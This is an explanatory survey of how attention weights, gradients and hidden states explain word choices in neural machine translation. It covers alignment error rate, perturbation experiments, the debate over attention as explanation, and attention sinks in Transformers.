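# Attention, gradients and hidden states as explanations of neural machine translation

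## How does a translation model choose a word, and what can an analyst observe?

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate sentences from one language into another. Developers train the network on hundreds of thousands or millions of translated sentence pairs, without giving it a dictionary or a grammar. So when a translation goes wrong, for example when the network writes *he* for a pronoun that has no gender in the original, an analyst has no rule to look up and can inspect only a long chain of arithmetic.

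Researchers have therefore looked for explanations in the network's calculations, mostly in its hidden states, attention weights and gradients. Hidden states are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes for each word position and passes on. Attention weights are the shares that different positions receive when the network averages such vectors. Gradients measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. What an analyst can learn from each about the choice of a word depends on where in the computation it arises.

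A translation model writes one word at a time. (In practice the unit is often a piece of a word, but the difference rarely matters here.) At every position it gives a probability to each entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually of some tens of thousands of entries. The sentence to be translated is the source, and the part of the translation already written is the target prefix. The probability of a whole translation y of a source x is then a product with one factor per position:

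P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to a particular next word, given the source and the target prefix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this a translation decision in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*.

The system looks for a translation with a high product of word probabilities, and that translation need not contain the most likely word at every position. Suppose one first word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another first word has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. The second pair is more probable, at 0.36 against 0.30. Translation systems therefore use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and drops the less probable ones. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine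 Translation* that an explanation method must therefore handle words that the model did not rank first at their position.

### One step of a recurrent model

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to translation. In earlier systems, an encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Quality fell sharply on long sentences. The paper's model keeps one vector per source word and lets the decoder use all of them.

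Their encoder first looks up an embedding for each source word, a vector the network learned in training. Two recurrent networks then run over the sentence, one from left to right and one from right to left. A recurrent network updates its hidden state at every word, using the previous state and the new embedding. Joining the two states at source position j gives a vector h_j. This vector centres on word j but also carries information from the rest of the sentence, so a weight on h_j is not a weight on word j alone.

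To produce the word at target position i, the decoder starts from its previous hidden state s_{i−1} and goes through five operations:

1. A small network scores every source vector against the previous state: e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j).
2. A softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that sum to one, converts these scores into attention weights α_ij.
3. The decoder takes the weighted average of the source vectors, c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j. This averaging over the source is cross-attention.
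4. It computes a new hidden state from the old state, the previous word and the average: s_i = f(s_{i−1}, y_{i−1}, c_i).
5. An output network turns s_i, c_i and y_{i−1} into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

The new word y_i plays no part in the first four operations.

### One step of a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which has no recurrence and passes information between word positions only through attention. Each word enters as an embedding of 512 numbers, added to a second vector that marks its place in the sentence. Without that second vector, the network could not distinguish one word order from another.

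The encoder is a stack of six layers, each with a self-attention step and a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Self-attention combines information from different positions in the same sentence. The layer computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant, gives a score. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. Each layer does this in eight parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

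The decoder also has six layers, and its input at each step is the word it has just produced. Each layer starts with self-attention, masked so that a position cannot draw on later target words. Next come cross-attention, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output, and a feed-forward network. Each of these three parts has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output. A vector can therefore travel up the stack without going through any attention weight, which suggests that the weights are an incomplete record of the computation. At the top, the network scores each vocabulary word by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and a vector stored for that word. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

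| Quantity | In the recurrent model | In the Transformer | Can it differ between candidate words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One set per step, over the source only | 48 sets per step over the source (six layers, eight heads) and 48 over the target prefix | No |
| Decoder hidden state | One vector per step | One vector per layer and step | No |
| Gradient | Needs a backward pass from one word's probability | The same | Yes |
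| Deletion test (the fall in a word's probability when an input word is removed) | Needs a second run without the input word | The same | Yes |

### What the model computes before it picks a word

The last column of the table matters most. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which a MarianMT model is translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French and has so far written *Vous ne pouvez pas amener*. The next word should be *votre*, the formal "your", but the informal *ton* is another candidate. English does not mark the difference, so the evidence has to come from the French already written.

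The Transformer computes its final hidden state once, then scores *votre* and *ton* by taking the dot product of that state with a different stored vector for each word. Both scores therefore share everything that went into the state, including all 96 sets of attention weights. An attention map would explain *ton*, which is the wrong word after *Vous*, just as well as *votre*, even if a heavy weight on *Vous* made it look like a good explanation of *votre*.

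Ding and colleagues consider two translations that are identical up to some position, then continue with words that translate different source words. The source word that explains the choice should differ between the two, but the attention weights are the same because the model computes them before it predicts either word. Recurrent models have the same limitation because, although their output network is more elaborate, the candidate word still enters only after the attention weights are computed.

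To compute a gradient, the analyst picks one candidate's probability and works backwards through the network to find how strongly each input embedding affects it. The results for *ton* can differ from those for *votre*, even with the same inputs. The effect of deleting a word also depends on the candidate. For example, removing *Vous* might lower the probability of *votre* and raise that of *ton*.

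Yin and Neubig tried this on their example, using the dot product of gradient and embedding, which can be positive or negative. When they simply asked why the model predicted *votre*, the dot product picked out only English words, which don't indicate formality. When they asked why it predicted *votre* instead of *ton*, by taking the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two words, *Vous* and *pouvez* also stood out. In another of their sentences, the model had to choose between *il* and *elle* to refer to a vase. The English *vase* mattered under both questions, but the contrast with *elle* also brought out the French *nouveau vase*, whose adjective is masculine. The five chosen examples show that the two questions can have different answers, but without a count over a test set, they don't show how often this happens.

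Attention is still relevant because the weights helped to build the state from which both probabilities come, and an analyst may reasonably ask what went into that state. But the weights cannot explain why one candidate received a higher probability than the other. A gradient can differ between candidates, but it can still be wrong about all of them.

### Forced and free decoding

A question about *ton* requires the model to score a word it did not generate. In forced decoding, the analyst supplies a finished translation, and the model computes the probability of each word given the preceding words of that translation. Training usually works the same way. In free decoding, the model continues from the words it has generated.

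In *Inseq*, a software library for computing such explanations, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) studied how a model translates the Turkish pronoun *o*, which can mean "he", "she" or "it". They put 49 occupations into the template "O bir …" and had the model translate the sentences into English. With free decoding, it wrote *she* in only five. The probability of the pronoun it wrote had almost no correlation (0.01) with how far the occupation's workforce departed from an even split of men and women. The researchers then used forced decoding to score both *she* and *he* for every occupation. The difference between the two probabilities correlated with the share of women in the job (absolute rank correlation 0.44). Free decoding alone would have missed this because it produces only one of the two pronouns.

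Ding and colleagues warn that forcing can push the model towards words to which it assigns low probability, where its internal quantities may be noisy. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) points out that the supplied word may also differ from the one the model would have predicted, so an analyst who uses the attention weights to explain the supplied word may be linking them to the wrong prediction. Free decoding avoids both problems but produces a translation that no human has annotated. Recent work still uses both settings. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) computed explanations once for human reference translations and once for the model's own output.

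### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two explanations of why a model chose a word can disagree, so analysts need a standard for comparing them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that earlier authors had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

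An explanation can help people use a model without showing how the model made its prediction. In one invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who see the highlights would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. In translation, the temptation to mistake a plausible explanation for an accurate one is milder but constant, because a map that links each word to its dictionary equivalent looks right whether or not the model worked that way.

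Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor human-made correct answers. Their reasons are that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it (if they understood the model that well, they would not need one), and that an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. How to measure those degrees remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can only use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

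### Word alignment and its error rate

The oldest standard for judging explanations of translation is word alignment, a set of links between source words and the target words that correspond to them. It predates neural translation. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, asked annotators to mark clear links as "sure" and ambiguous ones as "possible", as with idioms, free translations and missing function words. Typically two people annotate each sentence. A link counts as sure only if both marked it sure, and as possible if either marked it possible.

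To compare a model with the annotators, an analyst usually links each target word to the source word with the highest score, whether that score is an attention weight or comes from a gradient. The alignment error rate (AER) then measures the disagreement:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here A is the set of the model's links, S is the set of sure links, and P is the set of possible links, which includes the sure ones. The bars denote the number of links in a set, and a lower value is better.

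The German sentence *Ich habe Hunger* (word for word, "I have hunger") translates as *I am hungry*. The links Ich–I and Hunger–hungry are sure. The link habe–am is only possible, because the two verbs rarely match outside this idiom. So S has two links and P has three. If a model's highest scores link *I* to *Ich*, *am* to *Hunger* and *hungry* to *Hunger*, two of its three links are in S and the same two are in P, so AER is 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. If the model had linked *am* to *habe* instead, AER would be 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 2) = 0. Leaving *am* unlinked would also give 0, because a missing link raises AER only if the link is sure.

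But *habe* on its own suggests *have*. To produce *am*, the model also needs *Hunger*, which makes *am* the right verb, and the *I* in the target prefix, which makes it *am* and not *is*. A faithful explanation could well rank *Hunger* first, and that would count as an error under AER. The *I* can't be scored at all, because AER compares target words only with source words. AER therefore measures plausibility, or how well an explanation matches annotators' judgments about which words correspond, and Och and Ney themselves describe that notion of correspondence as subjective. Ding et al., who relied on AER, suggested that researchers might do better to test such methods on tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

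Some target words have no source counterpart. Li and colleagues give a Chinese sentence whose English translation says that airfields were crowded "as a result of" flight delays, but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to the quoted words. Annotators leave such words unlinked, so there is no correct link to check an explanation against, and AER skips them. They made up 7.8%, 4.7% and 9.2% of the target words in the three test sets that Li and colleagues examined. The model still had to choose these words, and the target prefix may matter most for them.

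AER also depends on the decoding method. For the attention weights of a recurrent German-to-English model, Ding and colleagues found an AER of 42.8% under forced decoding and 33.6% under free decoding. Part of the gap may arise because the model assigns higher probability to its own words and its own translations are more literal. But the reference links also differed, because the researchers had to take those for the free translations from an automatic alignment tool.

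Attention weights can achieve a good alignment error rate (AER) without explaining why the model chose a word. A result by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, shows this most clearly. They read a Transformer's cross-attention one step later than usual, when the chosen word had already become the decoder's input, and they selected a suitable layer. Without retraining, AER fell by 7.0 to 10.2 points across three language pairs; for German and English it fell from 28.1% to 17.9%. The weights could now reflect the word because the model had already chosen it, but for the same reason they cannot explain the choice. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* makes this objection, arguing that the links improve but no longer show how the source influenced the output.

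## What do attention weights show in a recurrent translation model?

In earlier, phrase-based translation systems, word alignments actually explained the output. As the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out, the system built each phrase of the translation from one phrase of the source, so the link between them recorded where the words had come from. Neural models keep no such record, and attention weights looked like a natural replacement because they also connect each target word with words in the source.

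Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged this reading by printing the weights of their English-to-French model as heatmaps, grids with the source words along one side, the translation along the other, and lighter squares for larger weights. Most of the light squares lay along the diagonal because English and French word order is mostly similar. They left the diagonal where the order differs. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as *zone économique européenne*, the heaviest weight was on "Area" for *zone*, then moved back one word at a time.

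In another sentence, "the man" became *l'homme*. A one-to-one alignment would link *l'* to "the", but the choice between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* also depends on the word that follows. The model gave weight to both "the" and "man", which Bahdanau and colleagues saw as an advantage over one-to-one links. They judged the weights by intuition on four sentences, three of them drawn at random. The heatmaps were plausible, but nobody had yet tested whether they were faithful.

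### How closely attention follows alignment

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, measured the match on 508 German sentences with word links made by humans. They trained two recurrent German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. One of them, the "input-feeding" model, passes the result of each attention step to the next, so the decoder has some record of which source words have already received weight. Linking each target word to the source word with the heaviest weight gave an AER of 37% for the input-feeding model and 60% for the other. GIZA++, a standard alignment tool that predates neural translation, reached 31%.

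AER uses only the heaviest attention weight for each target word. When Ghader and Monz counted all the weights, just 54% of the attention fell on the source words that annotators had linked to the target word. The share was 73% for numbers and 68% for nouns, but 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as *off* and *up*.

For verbs, much of the remaining attention went to words that a human translator might also consult. Adverbs (including negation) received 16% of it, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects received 9% each. The model also predicted verbs better than nouns on average, even though its attention for verbs was much further from the human links. Ghader and Monz conclude that the remaining attention captures useful context. That may well be right, but they didn't test it by changing the weights, and verbs could be easier to predict for other reasons, such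 as the words in the target prefix. Punctuation received 14% of the remaining attention for verbs and 28% for conjunctions, which is harder to interpret as useful context.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the attention of six recurrent models from the University of Edinburgh with links from fast-align, another automatic tool. In five translation directions, the most heavily weighted input word matched fast-align's choice for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In the paper's example, the attention is off by one position throughout the sentence, yet the model translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. Fast-align's mistakes can hardly account for the gap, because the English-to-German model reached 77.2%.

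One possible reason for the shift is that the adjacent source vector, which also reflects its neighbours, contains enough information to translate the word. Ordinary training rewards the model for producing the right words, regardless of where the weights fall. A heatmap labels each vector with the word at its position, which was misleading for this model. Ghader and Monz's input-feeding model translated in the same direction with much better links, so the language pair alone doesn't cause the shift. An analyst would have to check each trained model for it.

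### Replacing the weights at one position

None of these comparisons can show whether a word depends on its attention weights, because that requires changing the weights and seeing whether the word changes.

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether changing the attention weights in a German-to-English model changed the words it produced. The model used two-layer LSTMs (a common kind of recurrent network) and a vocabulary of 50,000 words for each language. After it had translated the test set, the researchers went through the output one position at a time, replaced the attention weights at that position only, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. A change at one position therefore could not affect the words after it.

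In their opening example, the model translates a German sentence about making some material accessible to everyone, which ends *für alle verfügbar machen*. When it writes *accessible*, most of the attention weight is on *verfügbar* ("accessible"). When the researchers took all the weight off *verfügbar* and gave *alle* ("everyone") the most, the model still wrote *accessible*.

They altered the attention weights in three ways to contradict the original heatmap. The first shuffles the weights at random, but always moves the largest to a different word. The second gives every source position the same weight. The third removes the largest weight by setting that position's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which redistributes its weight among the other positions. If the model still predicts the same word after any of these changes, a different heatmap could have accompanied the same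 prediction. They used four further alterations to examine how the decoder uses attention.

| Alteration at one output position | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights | 33% | 6% |
| Make all weights equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the heaviest weight | 52% | 15% |
| **At least one of the three above preserves the word** | **68%** | **21%** |
| Set every weight to zero | 9% | 0% |
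| Use only the last source vector | 20% | 2% |
| Use only the source vector with the heaviest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the heaviest weight, make the others equal | 86% | 86% |

Function words, such as *the*, *of* and *is*, have little meaning of their own. Here they include punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. They make up 68% of the output, so the three contradictory alterations together preserved about 53% of all words. The true share must be at least as high, because the researchers tried only a few of the infinitely many possible sets of weights.

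The gap between 68% and 21% implies that the two kinds of word depend on the source to different degrees. Moradi and colleagues argue that function words rely more on the target prefix, and the results for individual words are consistent with this. The end-of-sentence marker survived in 94% of cases and *'s* in 95%. The content words that survived include many that English phrases make predictable, such as *bit* (88%), *course* (87%), *thank* (83%) and *states* (73%). After *of*, the model can predict *course* with little help from the German. Most nouns and verbs are not predictable in this way, so the model has to get them from the source.

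But function words also depend on the source. Setting every weight to zero preserved only 9% of them, all commas. Equal weights, which give the decoder an average of the whole source sentence, preserved 53%. So for many function words, the decoder seems to need some information about the source, but not from a particular position. The largest weight probably explains very little about why the decoder produced a word like *the*.

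### What a surviving word proves

A translated word can depend on its attention weights even if it stays the same when those weights are changed. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the score for *accessible* is 4 times the weight on *verfügbar* plus 2 times the weight on *alle*, and the best rival word scores 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, *accessible* scores 3.8. With weights of 0 and 1, it scores 2 and still wins. With both weights at zero, it scores 0 and loses. The weights determine the score in all three cases, but more than one set of weights gives *accessible* a higher score than its rival.

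The model still produced *accessible*, which rules out the claim that it chose the word because its attention was on *verfügbar* and would otherwise have chosen differently. This does not show whether the model used the weights it had. The row of zeros in the table suggests that it nearly always did, although part of the collapse may have occurred because the decoder never received a vector of zeros in training.

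Moving the attention weight may have changed the information available to the decoder less than it seems. In the German sentence, *alle* stands directly before *verfügbar*, so its vector probably carries information about *verfügbar* too, and moving the weight to it may have delivered much the same content. The decoder's hidden state also holds source information from earlier steps, whose weights the researchers did not change. Finally, the test records only whether the word stayed the same, so a word whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.40 would still count as preserved if no other word overtook it.

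Changing the weights at every step does far more damage. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* on a recurrent English–German model that scored 31.3 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much a translation overlaps with a human one. When they made the weights equal, random or shuffled throughout the translation, the score fell by 29.4 to 29.7 points, nearly to zero. Errors can accumulate because each wrong word enters the target prefix. A model trained with equal weights from the start scored only 10.4 points lower than the original, presumably because it had learned to translate without selective attention.

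The two experiments are compatible. A translation model needs its attention to produce a usable translation, but the word it produces at a given position often doesn't depend on the exact weights.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Moradi and colleagues adapted their test from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied recurrent networks for text classification and question answering rather than translation. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

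Neither held consistently. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. It was similarly weak when they compared attention with a ranking by the effect of deleting each word. The correlation with gradients was much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the weak agreement, because it mixes information from different words before attention gives each word its own weight.

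For the second property, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output, and they often found them. One network classified a film review as negative with most of its attention on *waste*. Another set of weights put the attention on *was* and gave the same score. They argue that the two words can't both be the main reason, so neither heatmap is a convincing explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded more mildly that attention in text classifiers "noisily predicts" how important an input is.

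Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* with two objections to the search for alternative weights. First, a model's attention weights are produced by a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Second, attention may offer *an* explanation without offering the only one, so finding another explanation doesn't make the original false. They add that a two-label classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to a single number, and a great many weightings will give the same number.

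They also found that on one set of news articles, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on a standard accuracy measure), so such a task can't help settle the question. Then they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This worked, but the imitators' weights could not differ as much from the original's as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. A simpler network that saw each word without context also mostly did worse with the imitators' weights than with the original's. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's.

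The two sides disagree about how much an explanation has to rule out, but they agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist, and say this should make anyone seeking the one faithful account of a prediction cautious. Jain and Wallace accept that the model may be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

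Jain and Wallace left translation out of their tests, and the results of Vashishth and colleagues show that the complaint about unnecessary attention doesn't apply to it. In their text classifiers, altering the weights at prediction time lowered accuracy by only about four points on average. They attribute the difference between classification and translation to how the networks compute attention. A classifier scores each word's vector on its own, so the weight acts as a fixed filter on that word, whereas a translation model scores the vector against the decoder's current state. The complaint about two-label outputs is also weaker for translation, because a predicted word that survives a change in the weights has to stay ahead of 50,000 others.

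Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection still applies in full. Moradi and colleagues also set the weights by hand, so they showed that the rest of the network can produce the same output with different weights, not that a trained model would ever attend that way. Their result still matters to an analyst who asks why this model wrote *accessible*, because it means the heatmap doesn't identify what the word depended on.

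*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the wider question as contested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers cannot establish causes by looking at attention weights unless they also intervene on the model.

### Training a model to depend on its weights

The Simon Fraser University group later measured how faithful attention is. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) defines faithfulness as the share of output words that change under all three contradictory alterations. An ordinary German-to-English model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words, close to what the 2019 results imply. A Czech-to-English model scored 78% and 33%.

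They then tried to raise the score by training a finished model further, with a penalty for giving its original word a high probability when the weights are wrong. The German-to-English model then scored 89% for content words and 86% for function words. Translation quality rose slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21 BLEU, perhaps because the model could no longer rely as heavily on the target prefix. Training a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words halved the spread of the weights but did not change faithfulness, so a sharp heatmap is no more trustworthy than a diffuse one.

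The scores by part of speech can be set beside those of Ghader and Monz, although the two groups trained different German-to-English models.

| Part of speech | Attention on the aligned words | Words that change with altered weights | The same, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Nouns | 68% | 63% | 87% |
| Adjectives | 66% | 68% | 87% |
| Punctuation | 55% | 19% | 70% |
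| Verbs | 49% | 47% | 80% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 42% | 78% |
| Determiners | 45% | 35% | 74% |
| Particles | 36% | 13% | 63% |

Most rows fall in a similar order in the first two columns. Where attention follows the human alignment, as with numbers and nouns, the output also tends to depend on the attention weights, so heatmaps are most trustworthy in these cases. Punctuation is the exception. More than half of its attention matches the human alignment, but the model usually writes the same mark when the weights change, so a heatmap can look right for a comma while explaining almost nothing about why the model wrote it.

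The extra training is a limited remedy. It rewards Moradi and colleagues' model for passing the same kind of test used to evaluate it. They did find that training against one alteration carried over to others. For example, training against shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. But a model could also pass by becoming sensitive to any unusual weights, regardless of which source word supports the prediction. The training also changes the model, so it can't help explain the outputs of a system already in use.

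## Why does a Transformer's attention often point to the full stop?

A recurrent translation model has one set of attention weights for each word it produces, whereas the original Transformer has 48 sets over the source, one per head in each layer. To show a Transformer's attention as a single set of weights, researchers therefore pick a layer and usually average its heads. The largest weight then often falls on the full stop or the end-of-sentence token, neither of which has any content to translate.

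### Picking a layer and averaging the heads

The choice of layer matters a lot. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) trained a German-to-English Transformer five times from different random starting points and took word links from the heaviest attention weights. AER averaged 68.4% over the layers, but was 47.7% in the best layer, the fourth or fifth of six. Figures for the best layer slightly overstate how well the method works, because finding that layer requires human word links.

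Layers differ in their attention partly because they deal with different target words. When the decoder has just received *a* and is about to write *student*, the early layers give most weight to *ein*, which corresponds to *a*, while the later layers give most weight to *Schüler*, which corresponds to *student*.

A single head's attention can be almost useless as an explanation. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-attention with a separate measure of which parts of a recording mattered, obtained by blanking out parts of it. In its English speech recognition model, the correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.52 for single heads and reached 0.59 for the average of the last layer's eight heads. But averaging all the weights can make it unclear which words are connected. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (Rikters,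 2018), which describes a tool for displaying attention, shows a 15-layer network whose combined weights seem to connect every source word with every target word.

### Errors at the end of the sentence

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà examined the errors that remain even in the best layer. They trained a German-to-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They tested it on 508 sentences with hand-made word links and averaged the four heads of each layer.

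The main example is the opening of a speech to a commissioner. In the reference translation, the speaker also greets the "ladies and gentlemen" present and wants to "begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". For many of the English words, the heaviest attention weight falls on one of the two closing tokens, which are the final punctuation mark of the German sentence and the end-of-sentence token that follows it.

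Ferrando and Costa-jussà sorted the errors into five types. In three of them, the wrong link is to a closing token, and it comes from an ordinary function or content word, a word with no direct German equivalent, or the last piece of a split word (*Burtone* is split into *bur*, *t* and *one*). These three types made up 60.6% of all errors in the best layer. The other two types were function words linked to the next content word, and links to some other wrong word. When the researchers read the weights one step later, with the word already chosen, the share of errors involving a closing token fell to 38.7%.

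### A heavy weight on a very short vector

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a source position with a large weight can still add almost nothing to the attention output if its value vector is short.

Suppose a head gives *Haus* ("house") a weight of 0.2 and the full stop a weight of 0.8, and their value vectors have lengths of 5 and 0.1. *Haus* then contributes a vector of length 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the full stop contributes one of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Nearly all of the head's output therefore comes from *Haus*, even though the full stop has four times the weight.

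The weight on the full stop still reduces how much the source contributes, because it leaves less weight for *Haus*. With all the weight on *Haus*, the head would have passed on a vector of length 5 instead of about 1. The decoder adds this output, through the residual connection, to the vector it has built up so far. If that vector also has a length of 5, the head's output is only about a fifth as long, whereas it would have been equally long with all the weight on *Haus*.

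Ferrando and Costa-jussà found such short vectors in their trained model, where the value vector of the end-of-sentence token had a length of almost zero in every head. They repeated the training from five random starting points, and each time one closing token ended up with a value vector close to zero. This was the end-of-sentence token in four runs and the final full stop in the fifth. So the full stop gets its attention weight because it is available in nearly every sentence, and another token can receive that weight instead.

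Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, saw similar patterns in the other layers and in a multilingual model that translates between 100 languages. Outside translation, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) collects examples from BERT (a Transformer that reads text but does not translate), image models and large language models such as Llama. The survey calls a token that absorbs attention in this way an attention sink.

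The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so a head that has no use for the source cannot give every position a weight of zero. It can get almost the same result by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose value vector is near zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies one-layer models on an artificial task in which a head should act only when a certain trigger appears. It proves that, to solve the task, the model must put almost all its attention on one fixed token, called a sink, wherever there is no trigger. A model can solve the task without a sink if the softmax is replaced with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds that a head giving all its weight to one token contributes nothing only when that token's value vector is exactly zero.

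Blocking attention to one token may not remove the behaviour. The translation model in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019) cannot attend to the end-of-sentence token. But one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's five runs settled on the full stop without this restriction, so a model with it could well do the same.

The effect can be much larger in a big multilingual model. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) added up the cross-attention of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages, over all layers and heads. When the model translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, the end-of-sentence token received 78% to 87% of the attention, punctuation about 3%, and content tokens 9% to 17%. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17% to 20%.

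Mutisya and Mugane recommend deleting the weights on punctuation and special tokens and rescaling the rest to sum to one. That makes the heatmap easier to read, but it no longer shows how far the model reduces the words' contribution by attending to the full stop. *Haus* gets a rescaled weight of 1 whether the original weights were 0.2 for *Haus* and 0.8 for the full stop, or 0.01 and 0.99, even though *Haus* contributes only a twentieth as much in the second case.

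### Ranking words by what they contribute

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. They start by rewriting the output of one head as a sum with one term per source position:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the encoder's vector for source position j. The matrix W_V and the constant b_V turn it into a value vector, and the matrix W_O converts that into the form that the decoder adds to its own vector. An ordinary heatmap displays α_ij, while the norm-based analysis uses the length (or norm) of α_ij f(x_j). To combine the heads of a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the heads' vectors for each source position before taking the length, so contributions in opposite directions can cancel.

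They first applied this to BERT, which gives heavy weights to a special separator token. For that token, the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heavier weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. The separator result fits an earlier finding that changing the weights on that token hardly affects BERT's predictions.

In the translation model, lengths gave better word links than weights did. Ferrando and Costa-jussà later tried a simpler method on the same setup. They kept the weights but ignored the closing tokens when they looked for the token with the largest weight. The table gives the AER in the best layer for all three methods.

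| How the source word is chosen | Weights read as the word is predicted | Weights read one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest attention weight | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Longest contribution | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Heaviest weight, closing tokens ignored | 39.3% | 23.5% |

Ignoring two tokens did slightly better than computing all the lengths, so most of the gain from the norm-based analysis probably comes from discounting those tokens. The right source word must also often have had the heaviest weight among the remaining words. Averaging the heads was a smaller problem. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà weighted each head by its influence on the output, AER at the moment of prediction fell only from 47.7% to 47.6%. Ferrando and colleagues reached 38.8% in 2022 by comparing each contribution with the attention block's whole output.

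All of these figures for the moment of prediction are still poor. Fast-align, which does not use the model, had an AER of 28.4% on the same test. One step later, when the links can no longer explain the choice, the contribution lengths and the weights without the closing tokens both have a lower AER than fast-align, but the plain weights still do not.

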